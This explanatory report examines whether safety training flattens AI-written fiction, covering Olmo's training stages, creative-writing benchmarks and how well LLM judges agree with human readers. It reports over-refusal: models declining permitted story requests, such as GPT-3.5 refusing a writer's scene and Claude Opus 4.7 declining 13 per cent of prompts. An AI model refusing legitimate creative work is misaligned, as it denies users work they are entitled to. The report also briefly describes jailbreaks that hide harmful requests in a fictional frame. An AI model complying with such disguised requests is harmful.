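# Creative-writing benchmarks and whether safety training flattens AI fiction

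## What is meant by flat AI fiction, and what is safety training?

People often ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are language models, to write stories. Readers, writers and researchers commonly call the results flat, and many of them blame safety training, the part of a model's tuning that aims to stop it from producing harmful text. This claim is hard to assess because "flat" covers several different faults, and people often say "safety training" when they mean all the tuning that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

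An invented example illustrates the complaint. Elias keeps the lighthouse above a small fishing village and has not spoken to his daughter Mara for eleven years. She comes home in a storm to tell him that the harbour board will automate the light. They quarrel over supper. By the second page he has shown her the letters he never posted, and she has forgiven him. They climb the stairs together and light the lamp, and the story ends with the moral that a light is only as strong as the people who keep it burning.

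The names and the setting come from real model output. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories by sending plain requests such as "Write a story" to four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. About half the stories contained the word "lighthouse", and more than a quarter had a character called Elias.

### Three senses of "flat"

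One complaint about the story of Elias is its stock phrasing, meaning the words, names and sentence patterns that models use far more often than human writers do. Users of these models often call this "slop". It is the easiest fault to count, since anyone with a large sample of human fiction can compare frequencies.

Another complaint concerns the plot. Elias and Mara's eleven-year silence ends over one supper. This is a tidy resolution, an ending that settles every conflict, usually happily or with a stated lesson. Literary theory distinguishes plot from wording. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) uses "fabula" for the events of a story in chronological order and "discourse" for the way a text presents them. An editor could rewrite every sentence of the story, and Mara would still forgive Elias by page two.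 The closing moral has to do with both, because it is part of the telling but settles whatever the events left open.

The last complaint is that the stories repeat one another, so the next request will bring another keeper, another estranged child and another lamp. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories from ten models with human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer one another's prompts. The study used human annotators and three automatic methods to measure how similar the narratives were. The models' stories resembled one another more than the human stories did. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic "mean" narrative. Their stories came close to individual human stories but lacked the variety of human authors as a group.

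A story can be well made and still closely resemble many others. A reader who meets a character named Elias only once may like him and would have no reason to mark the story down. Only someone who has read the other stories can see the repetition, so a method that scores one story at a time can miss it.

A story can also have one of these faults without the others. Changing Elias to Tobias removes a stock name but doesn't change the ending. A model could write in fresh prose and still give every story the same bleak ending. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define flattening more technically, as a measurable loss of variation both within stories and across them. They looked at how unevenly a story moves between topics, how strong its emotions are and how much style varies. They found that post-training, which is all the tuning that follows a model's initial training,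 narrows fiction in each of these respects.

### The stages of training

Commercial laboratories publish little about how they tune their models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes nearly everything about its Olmo models, including the training data and copies of the model from each stage of training, so much of the research on flatness relies on Olmo. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage for the current family.

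Training begins with a base model, which learns to predict text. Olmo 3's smaller version was trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) in its main training run. This training rewards only giving high probability to the token that actually comes next, so it favors good prose over bad, or kindness over cruelty, only as far as the corpus does. A base model given the opening of a hard-boiled thriller tends to continue in that style. Olmo 3's base training is not a pure example, because the Olmo team mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the later part.

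Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. It trains the model to reproduce example answers to requests. Other assistants wrote many of these answers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without writing out its reasoning first, the team replaced older answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones by GPT-4.1. Where those prompts ask for a story, Olmo learns to write one as GPT-4.1 would.

Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that this second model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the second model and trains on the pairs themselves, making the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The results of both methods depend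 heavily on who chooses. For Olmo 2, the previous generation, GPT-4o did. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the procedure, GPT-4o scored each answer for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following. The answer with the best average became the chosen one, and one of the others became the rejected one. None of the four criteria concerns literary quality or harm. Olmo 3 adds pairs that need no judge, because the chosen answer comes from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family.

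The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses tasks with answers that a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and a checker gives each a reward, such as 1 for a correct mathematics solution and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, weighting each answer *i* by its reward minus the group's mean, *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*). This stage can also affect fiction, even though a story has no correct answer, because the Olmo team included general chat. For open-ended requests, a language model acts as the checker and scores quality between 0 and 1.

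### What safety training consists of

Safety training is the part of post-training that aims to stop harmful output, such as working instructions for a weapon. It happens within the stages just described rather than in a separate one. Developers add safety examples or preferences to the material for mathematics, coding and conversation.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), safety training takes the form of refusals. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a recipe in which the model generates its own candidate replies: three answers to each harmful prompt and two to each harmless one, plus a refusal that a system instruction makes it give. The harmless prompts are there to guard against over-refusal. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which added safety demonstrations made models safer but also made them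 refuse harmless requests. A request for a murder scene is harmless but looks harmful, so over-refusal could plausibly affect fiction.

In preference training, raters or an AI judge favour the less harmful of two answers. Some methods penalise harm and balance the penalty against helpfulness. Developers also train models against adversarial prompts, or jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will comply. A fictional frame is a common disguise ("write a scene in which a chemist explains..."), so this training can affect stories fairly directly.

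Many services add a classifier, a separate model that checks the request or the reply and blocks what it classifies as unsafe. Because this filter doesn't change the writing model's weights, it can block a story but can't make the prose of the stories it lets through blander. Developers can also use a classifier to remove text from the training data, which could affect the prose because the model never learns from the removed text.

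The published prompt counts for Olmo 3 Instruct show where the safety material enters:

| Stage | What training rewards | Prompts | Safety prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Reproducing an example answer | 2,152,112 | 110,295 (5.1%) |
| Preference training (DPO) | Favouring the chosen answer over the rejected one | 259,922 | 26,671 (10.3%) |
| Reinforcement learning | Passing a check, or pleasing a judge model | 171,950 | No safety category |

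About 45 per cent of the safety prompts in SFT, and slightly more in DPO, come from WildJailbreak, a collection built around adversarial prompts. Safety prompts are a small share of the data in both stages, but that share doesn't measure their influence, and a few thousand examples can have a large effect on a model.

The effect on refusals is large. Latif and colleagues tested the released 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on harmful requests after each stage of training. On SORRY-Bench, a standard set of such requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 per cent of the time, the Instruct model after SFT 3.0 per cent, and the finished Instruct model 3.9 per cent. DPO raised the rate, even though it used a larger share of safety prompts than SFT. Most of the safe behaviour therefore appears during SFT, when the model also trains on about two million examples unrelated to safety. Comparing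 stories from before and after SFT therefore shows the combined effect of the safety examples and the other examples.

Safe behaviour does not prove that a model had safety training, either. The Olmo team made experimental models that skip SFT and DPO and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. For one of these, the reinforcement learning covered only following precise instructions, with no safety category in the data, and the model's unsafe rate on the same test was 10.3 per cent. The comparison does not explain why, but it suggests defining safety training by its purpose and data rather than by how cautious the finished model seems.

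### Where the hypothesis came from

Suspicion of safety training is about as old as writing assistants built on tuned models. In *Creative Writing with an AI-Powered Writing Assistant*, Ippolito, Yuan and colleagues (2022) asked professional writers to try Wordcraft, a story editor built on Google's LaMDA. One writer found it "very reluctant to generate people doing mean things". LaMDA's developers had fine-tuned it on conversations that annotators labelled as safe and sensible, and the researchers saw a conflict between that goal and good fiction. Another writer objected that the metaphors were simple and sensible, which sounds more like a result of training for sensibleness than of the safety training that accompanied it.

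*Creativity Support in the Age of Large Language Models* (Chakrabarty, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) gives the fuller account. Seventeen students from five American graduate programmes in creative writing wrote 30 stories with GPT-3.5 between February and July 2023. For each story, the writer supplied a genre and a plot, received a first draft from the model, and had up to three hours to revise it with the help of a chat window. In half of the stories, less than 35 per cent of the model's draft remained.

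In their comments afterwards, the writers touched on all three senses of "flat". One complained that the system produced the most obvious version of whatever he asked for. Another felt it wrote "exactly the same story over and over again with a new skin on it". Several objected to the endings, saying the model confused a satisfying ending with a happy and completely tied-up one, or closed with "Here is the lesson learnt". In the logs, one writer asked for alligators that were "not kind but unreadable and neutral", after the model had given an attacking alligator a look of sadness and regret. Another rejected an outcome as moralistic and optimistic and asked for a cynical story.

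GPT-3.5 also refused some requests outright. When a writer asked for more detail in a sex scene between two friends, it declined on the grounds that its replies had to suit a general audience. When asked to describe the apartment of a "man-hating feminist lesbian artist", it objected to stereotyping and offered colourful tapestries instead.

Chakrabarty and colleagues linked the refusals and moralising to safety measures, particularly RLHF, which they suggested may hinder writers who want to explore dark or complex themes. This explanation is strong for the refusals, which cited the model's content rules, but the moral endings could just as well have come from raters who liked uplifting stories and weren't thinking about harm. The writers themselves disagreed about the cause. One blamed the ethical perspective that comes with alignment (the general term for fitting a model to human values),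 another thought the model had learned to write essays instead of fiction, and a third thought it was averaging everything it had read. The study is best read as the origin of the safety-training hypothesis, because it could not test these explanations against each other. It used one model, whose training data OpenAI had not published, and had no untuned version for comparison.

Since then the idea has come to be taken for granted. *Creativity Demands Specialization*, a newsletter article promoting purpose-built fiction models, states as fact that "safety optimization" has made general assistants worse at creative work. The article offers no measurements, and it treats RLHF, content filtering, the reduction of factual errors and controllability as one thing. Researchers who blame tuning do not necessarily blame safety. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than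 Professional Writers* (2026) faults current alignment for pursuing helpfulness and clarity at the expense of the uncertainty that literature needs.

It remains to be asked whether the available measures can be used to separate the effect of safety training from the effects of whatever else a model learns in the same stages. Language models now score most creative-writing benchmarks, so a second question is whether judges that have been through safety training themselves can reliably detect flat stories.

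## How do creative-writing benchmarks turn a story into a score?

Most published scores for AI fiction come from an LLM judge, a language model that evaluates stories faster and at far lower cost than human readers could. The judge can mark one story at a time against a fixed list of criteria, and the average of those marks is the story's rubric score. It can also choose the better of two stories, and a formula then turns many of these comparisons into a pairwise rating, like a chess rating. Two public benchmarks, Samuel Paech's EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 and Lech Mazur's story-writing benchmark, have tried both methods and now rank models by comparison.

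### EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3

Paech built version 3 because version 2 could no longer separate the best models, which all got similar high marks from the judge. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, the new prompts are meant to test things language models do badly, such as humour, romance, keeping track of where people and objects are, and narration by an animal or an object. A high score therefore means that a model handles awkward assignments well, which isn't quite the same as writing well when it is free to choose what to write.

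Each model answers 32 prompts three times, which gives 96 stories. The repeats reduce the effect of luck. EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs*, which covers an earlier version of the test, says that three runs give a tighter confidence interval.

Every model writes with the same sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a "min_p" of 0.1. Temperature *T* raises the probability of each possible next token to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.7, a name that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely. The min_p setting then rules out every token with less than a tenth of the probability of the most likely one. If a model gives "Elias" a probability of 0.5, it can't pick any name below 0.05. These settings keep the prose coherent, but they also make a model's most likely choices more frequent, so the 96 stories probably vary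 less than they would with unadjusted probabilities.

A Claude model then scores each story individually on a rubric of 22 criteria. Paech first used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the judge named in Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, and later replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4. The leaderboard shows the rubric score separately. That score also provides an initial estimate of the tested model's rating, so that its early matches are against models of similar strength.

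In a match, the judge receives two stories that different models wrote for the same prompt. It picks a winner on each of nine criteria:

- character authenticity and insight
- interest and originality
- quality of writing
- coherence of plot, character choices and metaphor
- following the prompt
- world and atmosphere
- avoiding clichés in characters, dialogue and plot
- avoiding flowery wordiness and showy vocabulary
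- avoiding gratuitous metaphor

For each criterion, the judge also adds one to five plus signs to show how clear the win was. Judges can favour whichever story comes first, so the benchmark swaps the order of the two.

The results go into Glicko-2, a descendant of the Elo system used in chess. Glicko-2 also estimates how uncertain each rating is. Paech's version gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones. The program schedules more matches between closely ranked models and recalculates until the ratings settle. It then rescales the ratings to fix two older models, DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the much smaller Ministral 3B at 200, so that new entrants don't shift every other model's score. A full evaluation costs about $10 per model.

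LLM judges also tend to prefer longer texts, so the benchmark cuts stories to 4,000 characters (roughly 700 words of English) before judging, and longer stories lose their endings. According to EQ-Bench's repository for a sister test of emotional intelligence, that test shortens texts for pairwise comparisons but usually keeps them whole for rubric marking. If the fiction test works the same way, its main ranking can rest on stories whose endings, including any closing moral, the judge never read.

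The leaderboard has three other columns, which do not affect the rating. "Slop" measures how much stock phrasing a model uses, "Repetition" measures how much it reuses words and phrases across its stories, and "Vocab" gives the share of words with three or more syllables. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* points out that a model can have both a high rating and a high slop score.

Paech acknowledges biases that the benchmark doesn't control for. The judge may score its own writing higher, and it may favor either cheerful or dark stories, though Paech doesn't know which. It penalizes erotica severely. It may also favor stock phrasing, and its scores probably reflect other preferences in style and content that a given reader won't share. A large bias towards cheerful stories or stock phrasing would hide flatness, because the judge would reward happy endings or slop. In the documentation,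 Paech calls the test "not objective" and tells users to rely on their own eyes.

### What a difference in rating means

In the Elo system, a model that leads another by *d* points should win this share of their matches:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Evy's *best llms for writing*, a software vendor's guide, lists EQ-Bench creative-writing ratings for April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 2216 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 2024, a lead of 192 points. Under the Elo formula, *E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−192/400)), or about 0.75, so Opus should win about three matches in four. Evy wrongly attributes the verdicts to a panel of human raters; the judge is a Claude model.

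The 75 per cent is probably too high as well. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to write better stories. They then compared the trained model with the original on several benchmarks, and they published both the rating gain and the actual share of wins. The formula can therefore be checked against their results:

| Benchmark and judge | Rating gain | Wins the formula predicts | Actual wins |
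|---|---|---|---|
| EQ-Bench v3, GPT-5.2 | 577 | 97% | 69.3% |
| EQ-Bench v3, DeepSeek V3.2 | 524 | 95% | 65.4% |
| EQ-Bench v3, Claude Opus 4.5 | 105 | 65% | 59.2% |
| FictionBench, GPT-5.2 | 181 | 74% | 73.9% |

The prediction is almost exact on FictionBench, a separate test that counts only which model won. It is far too high on EQ-Bench v3, probably because v3 weights wins by their margin. A model that wins clearly can therefore build a large lead without winning much more often. A gap of several hundred points on the EQ-Bench leaderboard shows which model the judge prefers, but it doesn't mean the weaker model almost never wins.

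The scores in the table also depend heavily on the judge. All three EQ-Bench rows use the same training method, yet GPT-5.2 gave it more than five times the rating gain that Claude Opus 4.5 did. Motwani and colleagues warn that ratings from different judges are not on a common scale, but the shares of wins can be compared, and they differ by ten percentage points.

### Mazur's ten required elements

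Mazur's *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4* puts more weight on following a brief. In the December 2025 version, each model wrote about 400 stories of 600 to 800 words. Each story had to use ten assigned elements: a character, an object, a concept, an attribute, an action, a method, a setting, a timeframe, a motivation and a tone. The best-scoring story, by GPT-5.1, had to include a "beacon-tower custodian" and a broken crystal prism, take place after the collapse of civilisation, and have a tone of "thistle-blown hope".

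To choose these elements, a program draws ten random options for each category from large lists. Several language models each pick a set that fits together, and other models rate the sets for coherence. The set with the highest average rating becomes the brief. One category may stay empty if that makes the set more coherent.

Seven judge models, each from a different developer, marked every story from 0 to 10 on 18 questions. Eight questions covered craft, including character, plot, originality and prose, and together they made up 60 per cent of the mark. The other ten asked whether the story made real use of each element. Mazur combined the marks with a power mean, which lies closer to the weak marks than an ordinary average does:

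*S* = (Σ *wᵢ* √*xᵢ*)²

Here *xᵢ* is the mark for a question and *wᵢ* is its weight. A story with 9 for every craft question and 4 for every element would get (0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2)² = 6.76, compared with 7.0 under an ordinary weighted average. Each story's final score was the average over the seven judges.

Using a panel reduces the influence of any one judge's taste. When Mazur removed the judges one at a time and recalculated the rankings, no model moved by more than three places. However, this check can't detect a preference that all seven judges share, and they may share some because they are all tuned assistants.

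Mazur also asked whether language models can judge craft. It is much easier to judge whether a story uses a broken prism than whether its characters are deep. Marks on these two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.84. Mazur takes this as a sign that the craft marks measure something real, but concedes that only human validation could settle it. The correlation could also arise because a judge that forms a good general impression of a story marks it up on every question.

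### Why absolute marks gave way to comparisons

In April 2026 Mazur archived the 0-to-10 marks and made pairwise comparison the official score. The marks had separated many models poorly. In the December table, 13 of the 23 models averaged between 8.07 and 8.51. GPT-5.2 led GPT-5 Pro by 0.037 points, and even with nearly 2,800 gradings for each model, the uncertainty of that difference was about 0.02. Some judges had also used little of the scale. *LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark* reports that in the March 2025 version, Llama 3.1 405B occasionally gave a story 10 on every question, although its instructions told it to be strict.

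The meaning of a mark also changed between versions of the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, averaged 8.07 in March 2025, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much larger and later model, averaged the same in December. Between those dates, Mazur had replaced all the judges, lengthened the stories and changed the rubric.

Making a judge choose between two stories avoids the crowding of scores at the top of the scale, because the judge has to pick one even if it would give both an 8.5. Motwani and colleagues found the same advantage when they used judges to train a model. Their method, like Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, rewards a story for beating its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every story gets the same high mark. When they replaced comparisons with absolute marks and changed nothing else, the trained model's win rate against the original on FictionBench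 fell from 73.9 to 55.7 per cent.

In one of their results, the two kinds of score favoured different models. The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the trained model a slightly lower rubric score than the original, 40.0 against 40.8 out of 100, but preferred the trained model's stories in 59 per cent of direct comparisons.

When a benchmark rates models by comparing them, a model's rating can change even if its stories have not. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes this problem in Mazur's new ratings, which are centred on zero and depend on which models are in the pool. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, so it needs scores with a fixed meaning. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has frozen its own copy at the August 2025 scores.

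A pairwise rating ranks models only against each other, so it can't show whether the whole pool writes flat fiction. If every model did, one of them would still come first. EQ-Bench uses two anchors to keep its scores steady over time, but these are also language models, so their fiction may be flat too.

### The rankings in 2026

The two benchmarks disagreed about the leading models in April 2026. On EQ-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 2216, followed by GPT-5.5 with 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 1991. In Mazur's first pairwise ranking, which did not include GPT-5.5, two versions of GPT-5.4 took the top two places and Claude Opus 4.7 came third. The best GPT-5.4 version had an estimated 92 per cent chance of beating a typical rival. The two tests use different prompts, story lengths and judges, so the disagreement can't be attributed to EQ-Bench's Claude judge alone. Neither ranking covers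 models released since.

Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of the 400 story prompts in Mazur's benchmark, or 13 per cent. Mazur calculated its rating from the stories it did write, without penalising the refusals. Whatever caused them, the rating covers only the stories a model agrees to write, so a model whose safety training led it to refuse every dark prompt could still rank near the top.

### What a score for one story at a time leaves out

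Suppose a benchmark sends the request "Write a story" 96 times. One model replies every time with the same lighthouse story about Elias and Mara, word for word. Another writes 96 different stories, including a heist, a ghost story and a comedy. If the judge gives every story an 8, both models average 8.

Comparing stories in pairs doesn't reveal repetition. Each match sets one story by the first model against one by the second, so the judge never sees two stories by the same model together and can't detect that Elias appears again. Since the stories are equally good, each model wins half the time and their ratings come out equal.

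Real benchmarks use varied prompts, which stop a model from repeating a story word for word but not from retelling it in a new setting. A model could put an estranged parent and a reconciliation into all 96 of its EQ-Bench stories, and its score in the repetition column might barely change, because that column counts words and phrases. In the March 2025 description of his benchmark, Mazur argued that random elements force models to write diverse stories. Under its limitations, he also acknowledged that the judges grade each story individually and that plot devices, themes and character types may recur unnoticed. The random elements do force some variety, but it comes from the prompt rather than the model. The lighthouses that Hamilton and Mimno counted appeared when the prompt was plain and the model had to choose everything itself.

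There is good evidence that quality and variety don't always go together in practice. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) distinguish "point creativity", the ability to give one original answer, from "distributional creativity", the ability to keep giving different ones. They gave 55 tuned models several psychological tests of creativity, including the Divergent Association Task, in which the test-taker names ten nouns as unlike one another as possible. A program scores the list by how far apart the words are in meaning.

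GPT-5.4 got the highest score, and it used the word "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists. Each list looks inventive on its own, but a person who saw all 40 would suspect a memorised answer. Schapiro and colleagues also compared five base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised the average score from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. A measure applied to one answer at a time can therefore rise while variety across answers falls. The size of the drop may not carry over to fiction, because the test used lists of nouns.

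Models that scored well on this test also tended to have high EQ-Bench creative-writing ratings, with a correlation of 0.76. But test scores did not significantly predict how varied a model's answers were on either of two benchmarks built to measure variety.

### Gwern's case for rewarding variety

In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, the essayist Gwern argues that existing benchmarks don't penalize mode collapse, in which a model falls back on one safe style for everything. They score samples in isolation and reward whatever pleases most raters. Developers work on what benchmarks measure, so nobody fixes the problem. Gwern thinks the technical side is fairly easy and the lack of motivation is the hard part. He cites the music service Suno, whose songs had metronomic, ChatGPT-like lyrics until the company decided to treat this as a problem and released a better lyrics model.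 Benchmarks that penalized sameness would give other developers a reason to do the same.

Gwern proposes several dozen automatic tests, most of which score a set of outputs together. In one, a model writes a story, a program adds a one-line summary of it to the prompt with an instruction to write something different, and the process repeats until the model can no longer do so. In another, a model expands a summary into a story, condenses the story into a new summary and expands that again. The model scores higher the more rounds it completes before producing the same story twice in a row.

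The "shaggy dog" contest tests for tidy resolution. A model writes stories that are meant to have no point, and other models then name the moral of each one. The more closely their answers agree, the worse the writer scores, because agreement suggests that the story contains a neat lesson anyway.

Many of the proposals rest on embeddings, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. With *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) as the distance between two stories, the variety of *n* stories is the average over all pairs:

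*D* = 2/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*), for all *i* < *j*

The model with 96 copies of Elias gets exactly zero, and the model with 96 different stories gets a positive score. Nonsense would also score well on this measure, since random words are very unlike one another. Variety matters only among stories worth reading, so some of Gwern's tests also check quality. That check makes the score depend on the judge's tastes again. Gwern warns that a judge might reward a story for forcing a strange opening back to a conventional ending, because it rates the result "morally superior".

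When Gwern wrote the essay, he could not think of a benchmark that did this. Schapiro and colleagues use two that come close. Hivemind measures the average distance between a model's repeated answers to the same open question. NoveltyBench gives credit for each useful answer, but less if it is equivalent to an earlier one. Both consist mainly of short requests, such as for a riddle or a smartwatch feature idea, so they measure variety in general more than variety in fiction.

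Models that score higher on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, tend to get higher creative-writing ratings on EQ-Bench, which measures quality, with a correlation of 0.77. But they tend to give less varied answers on Hivemind, where the correlation between MMLU-Pro and variety scores is −0.59.

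## Do the scores agree with readers and professional writers?

A leaderboard built on an LLM judge is useful only if the judge's choices match those of people who read fiction. Researchers check this by giving the judge pairs of texts that people have already compared and counting how often it picks the text they preferred. Random guessing would match their choice 50 per cent of the time. Published figures for large models run from 42 to 73 per cent, partly because some of the human choices came from Reddit voters, some from trained annotators and some from professional writers.

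### Reddit votes

Judges do best on LitBench. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its stories from r/WritingPrompts, where members vote on each other's work. Each comparison pairs two stories that were written for the same prompt but received different vote totals. The test set has 2,480 pairs, and a separate training set has 43,827 pairs from before 2023.

Raw votes can mislead, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25 per cent. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so they kept a pair only if the winner was posted after the loser. Winners were longer than losers in 65 per cent of pairs, so the team removed pairs until winners were equally likely to be longer or shorter.

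Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also EQ-Bench's first judge, picked the more popular story 73 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 managed 71 per cent, GPT-4.1 70 per cent and the small Llama 3.1 8B 58 per cent. These judges worked from instructions alone. Fein and colleagues also trained reward models, the kind of model that learns to predict people's choices in RLHF. One type gives each story a score *r*, and training reduces the loss

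*L* = −log σ(*r*_chosen − *r*_rejected), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

One type of model scores each text, and its training loss shrinks as the winner's score rises above the loser's. A model of this type with only 8 billion parameters reached 78 per cent accuracy. A second type, which names the winner directly, also reached 78 per cent, but its accuracy fell to 72 per cent when the team trained it to write out its reasons first.

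To find out what voters preferred, the team fitted a simple, interpretable model to the pairs. Introspection, witty dialogue and warm family relationships made a win more likely, while sustained first-person narration and long explanations of an invented world made it less likely. An abrupt turn from despair to hope counted slightly against a story, so these readers may not like the quick consolations that critics find in AI fiction. But the model was right on only 61 per cent of pairs, which leaves much of the voting unexplained.

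LitBench consists of stories by people, whereas the leaderboards rank stories by AI, so a judge that does well on LitBench could still do badly on AI stories. Fein and colleagues tested their own reward model on stories that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote for 40 of the prompts. The reward model selected the best and worst story for each prompt, and 46 crowd workers compared the two. The workers preferred the story the model had rated best 56.4 per cent of the time, which is a small margin given that the alternative was the one it had rated worst.

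### Trained annotators

A judge might also score well by catching mistakes, without recognising good writing. Reward models reach 95 per cent on RewardBench, a standard test, but many of the answers they should reject are unsafe, are factually wrong or don't follow the instructions. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) built WritingPreferenceBench to remove such clues.

Twenty language models each wrote five responses to every request, across 51 kinds of writing, from fantasy and poetry to speeches and advertisements. An automatic screen discarded about 15 per cent of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, then marked the rest from 0 to 3. A 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of responses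 entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, their marks differed by at least one point and their lengths were not too different. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones.

The control for length was loose. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. LLM judges favor longer texts, so the difference probably helped them pick the preferred ones.

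They still did poorly. Averaging the published results over the models in each group gives these figures:

| Group | English, all writing | Chinese, all writing | English fiction | Chinese fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 LLM judges | 55% | 52% | 53% | 66% |
| 4 reward models that only give a score | 52% | 53% | 45% | 54% |
| 3 reward models that reason first | 67% | 62% | 69% | 72% |

Across all genres, the LLM judges were barely better than guessing. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the annotators on only 42 per cent of the Chinese pairs, so it usually chose the text they had rejected. The judges did better on Chinese stories, averaging 66 per cent, with Gemini 2.5 Pro reaching 80, but on English stories they were again close to chance. The 45 per cent in the table may be unreliable, because two of the four reward models have almost identical English results in every genre, probably through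 a copying error.

Ying and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs to reason before it scores. Their evidence comes mostly from one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which reached 82 per cent in English and 73 per cent in Chinese. The other two reasoning reward models scored between 50 and 63 per cent. LLM judges that reasoned did no better than those that didn't, and in LitBench written reasoning lowered accuracy.

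Newer judges still often disagree with the annotators. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested several on a sample of the same pairs. GPT-5.2, the judge that gave Motwani and colleagues' trained model its largest rating gain, agreed with the annotators 53 per cent of the time. GLM-5.1 agreed 59 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on, agreed 64 per cent of the time. Adding a rubric raised GPT-5.2's agreement to 57 per cent but did not raise that of the other judges.

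### Professional writers

The most direct criticism of EQ-Bench comes from Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation and so gains if automatic judges look unreliable. Its Hemingway-bench ranks models using more than 5,000 comparisons by screenwriters, poets, speechwriters and other experienced writers from Surge's own platform, who did not know which model had written which text. The ranking covers more than fiction, since the prompts include business documents and emails to landlords as well as bedtime stories and Beat poetry. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 took the first three places.

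Surge reports that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time". This is worse than chance, but it is the lowest figure Surge found, and the company does not give the typical figure or say how many comparisons the 43% is based on. The figure is also for the older judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same model agreed with Reddit voters on 73% of LitBench pairs, so its agreement with people depends heavily on the people and the texts.

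One of Surge's examples shows how a judge and a writer can disagree. The prompt asked for a short story in the style of the American novelist Rita Mae Brown about going from high school to college. One story came from the model then in second place on EQ-Bench, the other from Gemini 3 Flash. Surge's writers unanimously preferred Gemini's. One of them counted four metaphors in the first five sentences of the other model's story, including a hound with its "nose to bark, tail to the past", and called the effect excessive "to the point of parody". The story also strayed from the prompt by ending years after college, when the narrator had a law degree, two novels and an ex-wife. Its closing paragraph combined the earlier metaphors into what the writer considered gibberish.

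EQ-Bench's judge preferred this story on seven of nine criteria, with four plus signs for following the prompt and three for coherence. Gemini's story won on the other two, avoiding wordiness and avoiding poetic overload, but earned only three plus signs for them in total, against 28 for this story's seven. The rubric therefore covers this story's overdecorated prose but gives it very little weight. If EQ-Bench applied its usual cut at 4,000 characters, the judge may also not have seen the law degree or the final paragraph.

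Experts and LLM judges already disagreed about stories by much weaker models. In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) adapted a psychological test of creativity into the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which asks 14 yes-or-no questions about a story, grouped under fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten creative writers applied it to 48 stories. According to *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), the set contained one story from *The New Yorker* and one each by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 for each of 12 one-sentence plots, and three experts assessed every story. The AI stories passed between a third and a tenth as many tests as the professional ones. When language models applied the same tests, none of their results correlated positively with the experts'. The size of the gap between the AI and professional stories is now mainly of historical interest,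 since the models are more than three years old and *The New Yorker* is a very high standard.

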